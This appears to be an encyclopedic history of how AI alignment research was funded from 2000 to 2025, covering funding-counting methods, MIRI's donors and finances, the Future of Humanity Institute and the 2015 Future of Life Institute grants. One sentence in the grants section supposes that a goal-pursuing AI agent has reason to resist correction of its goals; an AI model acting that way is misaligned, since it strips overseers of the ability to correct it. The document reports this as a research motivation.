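# How AI alignment research was funded, 2000–2025

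## What counts as funding for alignment research?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. For more than a decade, only a handful of people at small charities and an Oxford institute worked on it. According to Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the two groups that did nearly all AI safety work in 2014 spent $1.75m that year. In 2025, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone made about $400m of public grants for AI safety, according to the 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*.

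The field grew enormously between those dates, but the two figures measure different things. Farquhar estimated what two organisations spent on their work in a year. The bulletin's figure adds up the grants that one funder listed, regardless of when the recipients spend them. To interpret almost any figure in the history of this funding, readers need to know which activities it covers and at what point between donor and researcher the money was counted.

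### Alignment research and AI safety

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and divides the research into two parts. "Forward alignment" is training systems to behave this way. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers have people compare a system's answers and then reward the kind they prefer. Forward alignment also includes work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise a system on tasks that people cannot easily check. "Backward alignment" means gathering evidence on whether the training worked, and governing the system accordingly. Its methods include safety evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

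Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, noted that some statements of the goal of alignment refer to human values and others to the user's intentions, which may be irrational, misinformed or harmful. A very fast system might also leave nobody time to instruct it step by step, so it would have to act well by default. The distinction between values and intentions matters a good deal philosophically but has little effect on how funding is counted, because a foundation that pays for "alignment theory research" does not state on its tax return which goal it means.

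Most funders report a wider category, AI safety, which includes alignment research, governance (work on laws, standards and company rules), evaluation of models, security, and programmes that train new people. The boundary between alignment and the rest of AI safety is unclear because *AI Alignment* treats evaluation and some governance as alignment work, and counts of AI safety funding also differ in what they include. Farquhar included organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) from machine superintelligence. He left out mainstream computer science on verification and control, however useful it might prove, because its relevance and budgets were hard to assess. Yet he included outreach and rationality training, although teaching people to think clearly is very different from researching a model's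 goals. He thought that one provider of such training, the Center for Applied Rationality, might account for more than a tenth of the field's spending in 2017.

### What the money buys

A research grant pays for salaries and, for experimental work, computing time on the processors that train and run models. Other grants pay for offices, courses and prizes. Good Ventures' *Form 990-PF* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists examples of most of these. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. That year it paid $1.25m to the Alignment Research Center for research related to AI alignment, and $979,080 to an Australian charity, AI Safety Support, for alignment theory. It paid the same charity $146,165 for a programme that trains engineers for alignment research. It also paid $250,000 for an office for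 an AI safety team at Harvard and $49,500 for a research prize.

Other entries are harder to classify. The Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, received $9.2m in two payments of "general support", which it could spend as it chose. Georgetown University received $17.9m for its Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, in a single payment about fourteen times the size of the Alignment Research Center's. Counting that payment as AI safety funding is defensible, but a total that includes it is useless as a measure of funding for alignment research.

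The amount of research a dollar buys also varies. By 2016, several key researchers had moved from charities and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar warned that these moves raised measured spending, possibly by much more than they raised output. In his model, a researcher who left a lightly funded charity for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much, perhaps while doing similar work. He also acknowledged that the same person might be worth far more inside a leading company.

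### Who pays

Six kinds of payer appear in the record.

- Individual donors give their own money straight to a charity or a researcher.
- Foundations hold the money of a family or company and have staff or advisers who select grants.
- Pooled funds collect from many donors and leave the choice to a few managers. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects.
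- Universities pay for professors and doctoral students, and research councils, the public bodies that finance academic science, award them grants.
- Companies mostly pay their own employees, though some also make outside grants.
- Governments run institutes of their own and pay for research elsewhere.

These funders also give money to one another. In regranting, a funder gives money to an intermediary, either a fund or a person, that chooses the final recipients. Good Ventures made four payments totalling $5.9m to the charities that then housed the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and the source of much of the field's philanthropic money. The return lists both funds in the stated purpose of each payment, so it doesn't show how much went to each fund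 or how much reached alignment researchers.

The first funders were individual donors, whose gifts started the Singularity Institute in 2000. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute was working on the subject well before 2014. In 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute, a charity, brought in many more academics, and researchers in industry began to take part. Open Philanthropy began funding the work in the same period, and by 2017 entire university centres depended on large grants. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, started in 2019. Governments began funding the work on a large scale only in 2023. The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. It made no AI safety grants in 2025, and the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $250m.

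### The records

US charities file a yearly financial return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the rules in the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, a charity must let the public inspect each return for three years, but it need not name its donors unless it is a private foundation. A reader can therefore learn how much a research charity received in a year without learning who gave it. Grants from private foundations are easier to trace, because foundations list the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant on their own version of the return, Form 990-PF.

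IRS Form 990-PF separates commitments, which are money promised, from disbursements, which are money paid out, often over several later years. News reports often conflate the two. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, a foundation reports its grants for the year in two columns. One includes grants paid "or accrued" (recorded as owed), and the other includes only grants paid in cash. The balance sheet lists "grants payable", the unpaid part of the foundation's commitments, including any it has not yet told recipients about.

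For the year to June 2023, Good Ventures reported $369.4m in the first column and $320.9m in the second, a difference of $48.4m. Nearly all of the gap arose because the foundation committed to grants faster than it paid them, which raised its grants payable by $46.9m, from $141.3m to $188.2m. Both totals are correct, but they cover everything Good Ventures supports, including chicken welfare and the treatment of malnutrition in Chad, so neither is a figure for AI. The return is also labelled 2022 although half of the period falls in 2023, which could mislead anyone building a table by calendar year.

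Foundations' own grant databases are quicker to use but less complete. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving commits to listing the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months. It groups some similar grants together and withholds a few that could endanger recipients or undermine their work. Because of the delay, its database probably understates funding for the most recent year. The bulletin's $400m also leaves out non-public grants, whose total its author did not know. Coefficient Giving's approvals are a good guide to what gets paid. It cannot legally guarantee a grant until its outside funding partners approve it, but over 99.5% of the grants it had conditionally approved were funded.

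Pooled funds keep similar lists. *EA Funds has a public grants database* announced a database that lists each grant's fund, grantee and amount, with a summary of the project. The fund managers had previously published reports explaining each grant, but found these time-consuming to write.

The first record of many government programmes and corporate gifts is an announcement made before the money is paid. The bulletin lists $10m in 2025 donations from Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and cites the launch notice of a $10m programme. The notice is good evidence that the money was promised, but it does not establish that the recipients had it by December.

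Companies seldom publish what they spend on alignment, so outsiders estimate it from the number of people working on it. Farquhar asked researchers inside and outside the companies how much of their time individual employees spent on AI safety, then assumed a cost of $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. He thought that Google DeepMind had three to four such researchers at the end of 2016, which implies spending of $0.9m to $1.2m a year. He described these estimates as very rough. They depend on who counts as a safety researcher and on a cost per researcher that no company had confirmed.

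### One grant, several totals

Counts of the same funding can differ widely even when made in good faith. In a hypothetical case, a foundation promises $10m for alignment research, paid in equal instalments of $2m a year for five years. It allocates $9m to a university centre and $1m to a regranting fund. In the first year, the foundation pays $1m to each, and the fund grants all its money to individual researchers before the year ends. In each of the remaining four years, the full $2m goes to the university centre.

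| Method of counting | Year one | Year two | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's commitments | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Foundation's disbursements | $2m | $2m | $10m |
| Foundation's commitments plus the fund's grants | $11m | $0 | $11m |
| Foundation's disbursements plus the fund's grants | $3m | $2m | $11m |

Counting commitments shows a boom in the first year and a collapse in the second, while counting disbursements shows level funding throughout. Neither count is wrong, and over five years they agree. The $11m figure is wrong because it includes the fund's $1m twice, once as part of the foundation's promise and again when the fund passes it on. Unlike a difference in timing, this double counting does not disappear when more years are added.

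Counting each dollar at a single point in the chain avoids double counting. Farquhar counted money where the work was done. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford ran an AI strategy centre, SAIRC, with money that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had given to the Future of Life Institute for regranting. Farquhar entered this money once, under the Future of Humanity Institute. A list of donors' gifts, intermediaries' grants and research budgets would have included the same dollars three times. He still warned that, with so much regranting in the field, he might have counted some money twice. The bulletin gives a similar warning, because Coefficient Giving funds another grantmaker on the list, BlueDot Impact, and AISTOF, a multi-donor fund, makes some of its grants through Manifund, an open funding platform.

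Farquhar also counts grants in the years he estimates recipients spent them, because universities spend grants slowly. For the Future of Life Institute's 2015 awards, he assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. A table of commitments would list the full amount under 2015.

From here on, the wording or context of each figure therefore shows whether the money was promised, paid or estimated, and whether it was for alignment research or wider AI safety. Good Ventures paid the Alignment Research Center $1.25m for alignment research. It also paid the Center for AI Safety $9.2m, which counts as wider AI safety because the grants did not restrict how the money was used. Farquhar's $300,000 for a company researcher is an estimate, and so is any total that includes it.

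## Who paid for the Singularity Institute and its successor, MIRI?

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the US state of Georgia on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky, who was 20, had been publishing essays online about how to design a superhuman AI, and the Atkinses provided the money. The charity renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By then it had depended for several years on Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and a few other rich donors. Its largest gifts came later, from Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency holders.

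### The founders' money

The institute's early tax returns gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology that cites documents of the time. Yudkowsky used "friendly" to mean that the system's goals would keep it benevolent. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he wrote in 2001 that the institute was studying such goals, as well as AI able to understand and modify itself, and had begun to promote friendly AI to other projects. Its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity, the creation of intelligence greater than any human's.

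In May 2007 the institute restated its mission as developing safe, stable and self-modifying general AI, which still meant building such a system. From 2010 the mission was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to foster a community of researchers. In 2013 MIRI listed research first among its purposes and building a smarter-than-human system last, with the qualification "as necessary".

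The early donations are therefore hard to classify. Work on a machine's goals is alignment research by today's definition, but donors were also paying for an attempt to build the machine. In July 2001 the institute began developing Flare, a programming language for AI, and cancelled it in 2003.

The size of the Atkinses' gifts is hard to establish. *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's tax returns by someone deciding whether to donate, has no data for 2000 or 2001. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives figures from the returns only from 2010, though it links to older returns. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists donors of $5,000 or more who wish to be recognised, and it does not include the Atkinses. The earliest returns would show how much the institute received, but not necessarily from whom.

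The couple's support ended in November 2002. Yudkowsky (2002), *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, includes Brian Atkins's announcement that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially because of their personal finances, though they still thought it well worth helping. Atkins added that the donations in its main fund were safe. The message's subject line suggests that the couple had been paying for Yudkowsky's research fellowship separately from that fund. The institute's returns fit this reading. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research, and it reported that no public funds went into them because he was also an officer of the charity.

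In its newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Singularity Institute thanked two major donors for March and April, Edwin Evans ($7,000) and Mikko Rauhala ($1,200). It reported a balance of about $32,400 at the end of 2004.

### Thiel and the large donors of 2006–2009

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December, Thiel offered to match donations made before 19 February 2006 dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. Rice records the drive as a success, which would mean it raised about $200,000 including his match, roughly six times the institute's balance at the end of 2004. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. He also helped start the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI and other emerging technologies, which was first held at Stanford in May 2006.

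The move may have brought in Thiel, but this is a guess. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the review of the returns, suspected that Thiel would never have supported an institute in Atlanta. The order of events is consistent with that explanation, but also with others.

Donations rose sharply from 2006, and the reviewer attributed the rise to large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. These names are public only because the institute's 2009 return disclosed large donations from the previous few years. The reviewer concluded that the institute could not have provided the services it did without Thiel's initial support, and that it would have to cut back if it lost any major donor.

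The reviewer had no connection with the institute and had never given to it, but finished the review intending to donate. That shift in attitude affects some of the review's judgements, such as the claim that the institute spent its money very efficiently. It matters less for the donors' names and amounts, which came mostly from the filings. The reviewer had expected to find a broad base of small donors, and admitted being badly wrong.

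From 2006 the institute paid its officers salaries instead of research grants. The Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. In 2009 the institute opened a visiting fellows programme for students and held a larger Summit than in 2008, but its total spending fell. It took in more than it spent in every year of the period except 2008, when it spent part of its surplus from 2007. Even so, it never saved enough to cover a year of its costs.

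A theft in 2009 hurt the institute because it had so little in reserve. It reported losing $118,803, or 19% of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. According to Rice, Amy Willey Labenz, an intern, discovered in November that a former contractor had embezzled the money. The institute made her its chief compliance officer and later recovered some of the money through legal action. In 2011, a commenter on *SIAI* who knew the institute's affairs wrote that board members could now check its bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. The board had also largely changed. It consisted of Yudkowsky, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, and three major recent donors, so the people who supplied much of the money now also supervised how the staff spent it.

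### The budget of early 2011

Two other donors later followed Thiel in matching donations. Evans, who had given $7,000 in 2004, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. In the appeal, which Kaj reposted in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Tallinn explained that he had found no organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously as the institute did. He thought the institute was worth following across ten time zones.

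Institute staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that before donating, Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. This account comes from the institute he went on to fund, but it is consistent with his later giving.

Karnofsky's notes of that February 2011 conversation contain the most detailed budget of the institute's first decade. Expenses ran at about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer around $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. It gave everyone room and board, and three people also received $1,500 a month. The Summit made a small profit. Over the previous year the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel.

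Those figures imply that Thiel supplied between 36% and 50% of the institute's income, but they were rough, and both sides agreed to publish them as estimates. The return for 2010 lists revenue of $914,898, including $756,002 in donations, and expenses of $644,669. If all of Thiel's $250,000 arrived in 2010, he provided about a third of the donations and a little over a quarter of the revenue, so the institute still depended heavily on him, though less than the interview suggests.

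Karnofsky also asked what the institute would do with more money. The staff had no immediate plans, though they thought of improving their living and working space. They liked to keep a small surplus in case a good hire or a conference came up. They said a project to build a friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but only once the theoretical groundwork and the right team were in place.

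These answers did not help the institute with donors. At the end of 2011, in the discussion of *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, someone writing on the institute's behalf called the answers problematic and said they had misrepresented its position. By then the institute had published a strategic plan and a list of projects donors could support, but donations still fell in 2011, to $664,211. Karnofsky published a much longer criticism of the institute in May 2012.

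ProPublica's data cover the charity's accounts from 2010 onwards. In the table, net assets are what the charity owned at the end of each year minus what it owed.

| Year | Revenue | Of which donations | Expenses | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91m | $0.76m | $0.64m | $0.44m |
| 2011 | $0.95m | $0.66m | $0.96m | $0.43m |
| 2012 | $1.63m | $1.01m | $1.31m | $0.75m |
| 2013 | $1.72m | $1.33m | $0.70m | $1.78m |
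| 2014 | $1.13m | $1.24m | $0.95m | $2.19m |
| 2015 | $1.66m | $1.58m | $1.65m | $2.26m |
| 2016 | $2.36m | $2.28m | $1.76m | $3.10m |
| 2017 | $5.94m | $5.85m | $2.12m | $7.65m |
| 2018 | $5.71m | $5.52m | $3.66m | $8.91m |
| 2019 | $4.76m | $4.55m | $6.05m | $8.62m |
| 2020 | $7.84m | $7.63m | $7.72m | $9.56m |
| 2021 | $25.56m | $25.77m | $6.81m | $29.61m |
| 2022 | $1.91m | $1.60m | $5.33m | $23.76m |
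| 2023 | $1.86m | $1.20m | $6.88m | $19.66m |
| 2024 | $1.53m | $0.60m | $6.51m | $15.24m |

Donations exceed revenue in 2014 and 2021 because the charity sold assets at a loss in those years and subtracted the losses from revenue on its tax return.

### The end of the Summit and the new name

Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. The institute became MIRI on 30 January 2013. That April it published a strategy that moved effort from public outreach to the mathematics of friendly AI.

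The Summit had provided a large part of the institute's gross income. Revenue from services, nearly all of it from the Summit, was $282,134 in 2011, or 30% of the total, and $295,086 in 2012, then fell to $1,203 in 2013. Because the conference cost about as much as it earned, the institute lost little by giving it up. Expenses fell by almost half in 2013 and donations rose by about a third, so MIRI ended the year with enough savings to cover two and a half years of spending at the 2013 rate.

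The price Singularity University paid for the Summit is unclear. The institute reported $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after reporting none in 2010 or 2011. Some of this money may have come from the Summit, but the summary data do not separate it from other asset sales.

A better argument for keeping the conference was that it attracted future donors. The reviewer of the early returns had made this point in 2011, expecting the Summit's visibility to "plant seeds" for fundraising. By 2013, however, MIRI was also finding donors through Yudkowsky's writing. He had founded the forum LessWrong in 2009, and in 2010 he began serialising a long Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking online. Rice cites surveys in which at least four of MIRI's major donors of 2013 had first come across the organisation through that story. MIRI received $1.33m in donations that year,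 so four major donors were a significant group.

MIRI remained small but was large for its field. In 2014 it spent $947,787, equal to more than half of Farquhar's estimate for the field's two main groups that year.

### Gifts in cryptocurrency

Around January 2014, Jed McCaleb, the developer of the payment network Ripple, gave MIRI $500,000 worth of XRP, the network's cryptocurrency. The gift equaled 40% of the donations MIRI reported for the year. Cryptocurrency is harder to budget than cash because its price can change a lot before the charity sells it. MIRI lost $129,329 on sales of assets in 2014, though the summary data do not show which assets it sold.

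The next surge came in 2017, when MIRI's revenue was two and a half times that of 2016 and its net assets more than doubled. Its December fundraiser brought in over $2.5m from more than 300 donors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970 of that in Ethereum. An anonymous Ethereum investor also gave at least $500,000 during the year, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. Open Philanthropy also awarded MIRI $3.75m over three years in 2017.

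MIRI used the new money to grow, and its expenses rose from $2.12m in 2017 to $7.72m in 2020. But its annual public fundraisers raised less. The 2018 fundraiser brought in $951,817 from 348 donors, and the 2019 one $601,120 from about 260, which was only 13% of all donations that year. In a review of the 2019 result, MIRI gave several possible reasons, though nobody measured how much each contributed. Cryptocurrency prices had been weak. MIRI had kept most of its research private since 2018, which made it harder to show donors what they were paying for. Some supporters combined several years' gifts into one for tax reasons, while others had left well-paid jobs to work on the problem directly. Donors also seemed less convinced that MIRI needed their money.

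By 2020 MIRI's income depended on a few grantmakers. Open Philanthropy awarded it $7.7m over two years in February, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, gave $300,000 in March, half of what MIRI had projected. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that year.

In May 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6m in MKR, the token of a lending project on Ethereum, and Buterin gave $4.4m in Ethereum. The two gifts made up more than three quarters of the year's donations. By the end of 2021 MIRI had net assets of $29.6m, enough for more than four years at its rate of spending at the time. A year earlier it had enough for about fifteen months.

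MIRI could spend no more than $2.5m of the larger gift a year, a little over a third of its expenses in 2021. The limit gave MIRI a dependable income but prevented it from using the gift to expand quickly. Because of the limit, MIRI's 2021 revenue, which includes the whole gift, is a poor guide to how much research the money paid for that year.

In late 2021, MIRI tried to buy more research by offering $200,000 for a first set of text adventures whose writers recorded the thinking behind each step, and a further $1m to expand the collection. Few people submitted anything, and MIRI closed the project in 2024.

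### Living on reserves

Donations to MIRI fell sharply after 2021. From 2022 to 2024, it received $3.4m from donors and spent $18.7m. In 2024 it earned $619,340 from its investments, more than the $595,907 it received in donations. By the end of that year its net assets had fallen to $15.2m, about half their peak.

Donations probably fell more because of MIRI's reserves than because supporters lost sympathy. If supporters already doubted in 2019 that MIRI needed their money, they had far more reason to doubt it when MIRI held almost $30m. MIRI had also stopped its newsletter and most public communication in July 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. But large donors may have given less for unrelated reasons, and the totals alone can't establish why donations fell.

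Salaries and other compensation made up about two thirds of MIRI's spending in 2024. Yudkowsky's pay that year was the highest, at $599,970, compared with the $80,000 that staff had quoted to Karnofsky in 2011.

MIRI's spending also shifted away from alignment research in 2024. It set up a team to work on technical questions of AI governance and adopted a communications strategy that aimed to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In June its agent foundations team, which had worked on the mathematical theory behind alignment, left to continue independently. Counting all of MIRI's spending as alignment research is reasonable for 2016 but too generous for 2024, when much of the budget went to other AI safety work.

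### Lifetime totals

MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history. Its list of named donors, as of 30 April 2026, gives the following totals for the largest.

| Donor | Lifetime total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.93m |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.41m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.37m |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.63m |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.63m |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.10m |
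| Long-Term Future Fund | $0.79m |
| Jed McCaleb | $0.77m |
| Loren Merritt | $0.75m |
| Edwin Evans | $0.64m |

Thiel gave $1,627,000 in total, about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave, but that comparison understates his importance. His gift of $250,000 around 2010 helped keep the charity running when its yearly expenses were half a million dollars. The same sum would have covered about two weeks of MIRI's spending in 2024. His gifts whose amounts are public, including the full $100,000 match of 2005–06, add up to $475,000, so he must have given more than $1.1m at other times. MIRI lists his foundation among past contributors, meaning it gave less than $500 in the five years before the list's date.

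Tallinn's entry on MIRI's list also understates his support. Including grants from his Survival and Flourishing Fund, he may have given as much as $5m, although other donors give through the fund too. MIRI's totals for current donors include "matching funds leveraged", the money that a matching donor added because of their gifts. If the list also credits that money to the matching donor, adding up the entries would count it twice.

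Several of the smaller donors worked for MIRI or helped to run it. Evans became chairman of its board. Blake Borgeson, another board member, gave $510,492. Nate Soares, executive director from 2015 to 2023, gave $33,230.

The list includes only donors who asked to appear on it. Zahra is missing, although his 2007 gift alone was 25 times the minimum. The anonymous donor of the $15.6m is also missing. MIRI places an unnamed Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, presumably the same person, first among its largest contributors, ahead of Open Philanthropy. The named donors on that page are ordered from the largest total to the smallest. If the anonymous donors follow the same order, this investor has given more than $15.9m and is the largest donor in MIRI's history. The page also describes a different Ethereum investor who gave in 2026. That person's position implies a gift of between $1.6m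 and $5.4m, more than MIRI received from all its donors combined in 2024.

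## How did the first money reach university researchers?

MIRI could take money from anyone who shared its concerns, but university researchers usually depend on academic funders. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that these funders prefer prestigious subjects that have a track record and a clear target and fit within one discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute had none of these advantages when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005. Its first money came from a rich benefactor with a general interest in the future. Academics elsewhere had to wait another ten years for a grant competition specifically for AI safety.

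### The Oxford institute's first decade

James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford over £70m in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how, before the gift, Bostrom heard that Martin planned to pay for research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the money, paid through what is now the Oxford Martin School, covered a few researchers for three years.

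Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, gives the institute's main sources of income up to 2016.

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m |

The four amounts add up to about £4.2m, or less than £400,000 a year. Sandberg puts the shares at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which matches the amounts to within two percentage points. These shares leave out the European Union's funding for one of the institute's first projects, on the ethics of human enhancement, and the $1.8m that the institute's researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The shares are therefore a better guide to who kept the institute open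 than to its whole income.

In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg remembers strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship, and says the group sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, so the pressure also affected whom it could hire. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. Sandberg thinks a fair amount of this work may have been done to satisfy grants.

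He also quotes an online comment by someone at the institute, who explained that without enough unrestricted donations, the group had to pursue academic grants, which required work on less important questions. Private donors might then see that work and decide not to give, leaving the institute even more dependent on those grants.

Amlin's money also came with a research topic. Insurers rely on the same few models of catastrophes, so an error in one model could hurt many companies at once. The institute studied this danger and in 2015 produced a system for scoring it. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and the institute later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford group.

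AI became a main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2011 and 2012, the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as its technical AI safety researchers. It had also just secured its second large grant from the Martin School, for research on long-range technological change. That purpose was broad enough to include AI, which probably made the change of direction easier. The grant also covered other work, including a much-quoted estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, so not all of the £1.2m counts as funding for AI safety.

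*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and both Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. The institute's income rose substantially after that.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 competition

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which Tallinn paid for. The charity also published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then promised $10m, saying he agreed with leading AI researchers that safety was important. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), most of the gift would go to technical research on AI, and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and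 policy.

The charity planned to distribute the money much as a government science agency would. In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute (2015) offered about $6m to researchers at universities and other nonprofit institutions, for projects of up to three years. Experts would review the applications in confidence. Most awards would be project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000, and a separate category would pay for research centres.

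Nearly 300 applicants sought grants from the Future of Life Institute, a charity, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. They asked for $105m in total, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and the institute awarded $7.1m to 37 of them. That was about one applicant in eight and about 7% of the money requested.

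The awards exceeded the advertised $6m because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Its staff had followed the competition closely and concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy also wanted to solve a problem with the terms of Musk's gift. His contribution to the round was capped at $6m, and the charity had to pay it out at $2m a year for three years. A one-year project costing $150,000 would use part of the first year's $2m but none of the next two years' money, so the panel could not allocate the whole budget if it chose any short projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, also helped redesign about ten project budgets, in some cases by spreading the costs over a longer period.

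Published totals for the competition vary. The "recommended" awards in the annual report add up to $6.7m, not $7.1m. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page, gives $6.5m. Administrative costs or changes to grants after the announcement may explain the difference. The largest figure, $11m, is in the title of the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It presumably combines all of Musk's $10m with Open Philanthropy's contribution, but the institute was holding $4m of Musk's gift for later rounds. The institute paid out only about $2.6m in research grants during 2015, because most of the payments were first instalments.

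### The winners

The seven largest awards took almost half of the money.

| Lead researcher | Institution | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford, with Cambridge | A research centre for AI strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi | University of Padova | Safety and ethics in collective decisions | $275,000 |
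| Percy Liang | Stanford | Detecting failures in AI systems | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | Reliable reasoning about probabilities | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | Inferring human values | $227,212 |

Several projects were alignment research in the strict sense. Evans wanted to improve algorithms that infer what people value from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want, so they could produce wrong results when someone procrastinated, for example. His project aimed to infer people's preferences even when they acted impulsively or planned badly.

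Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human operator would have told them to do if asked. Such a system could work faster than one that waits for instructions, but it would be dangerous if it mispredicted the operator's wishes. Fallenstein planned to build simple mathematical models of agents that let their programmers correct mistakes in their goals, because an agent that pursues a goal usually has a reason to resist changes to that goal.

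Other winners worked on making ordinary AI systems more dependable. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to develop algorithms that would recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously and ask people for help. Alex Aiken of Stanford proposed software with mathematical proofs that its reasoning about probabilities was correct. These projects could help with alignment, but they would also interest engineers who weren't worried about superintelligence.

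Some of the grants had little to do with alignment. Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons, Michael Wellman studied threats to the financial system, and Michael Webb studied the effect of AI on the economy. Peter Asaro proposed a book on who should be legally liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. The $6.7m therefore covers neighbouring subjects as well as AI safety. Going by the affiliations in the annual report, about 85% of it went to university researchers.

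Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute received the most money. Sandberg's figure of $1.8m matches the sum of their three awards: $1.5m for Bostrom's centre, $227,212 for Evans and $119,670 for Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was modelling which kinds of AI safety work deserved priority. That is more than a quarter of all the money in the list, but the Oxford institute may not have kept all of it. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the largest award as a joint £1m grant to the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

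### What the competition achieved

The fullest assessment is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half after the projects began. It is fairly critical, even though it is not independent. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the competition, and the update reports the views of two staff members, one of whom, Dewey, had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy as a programme officer.

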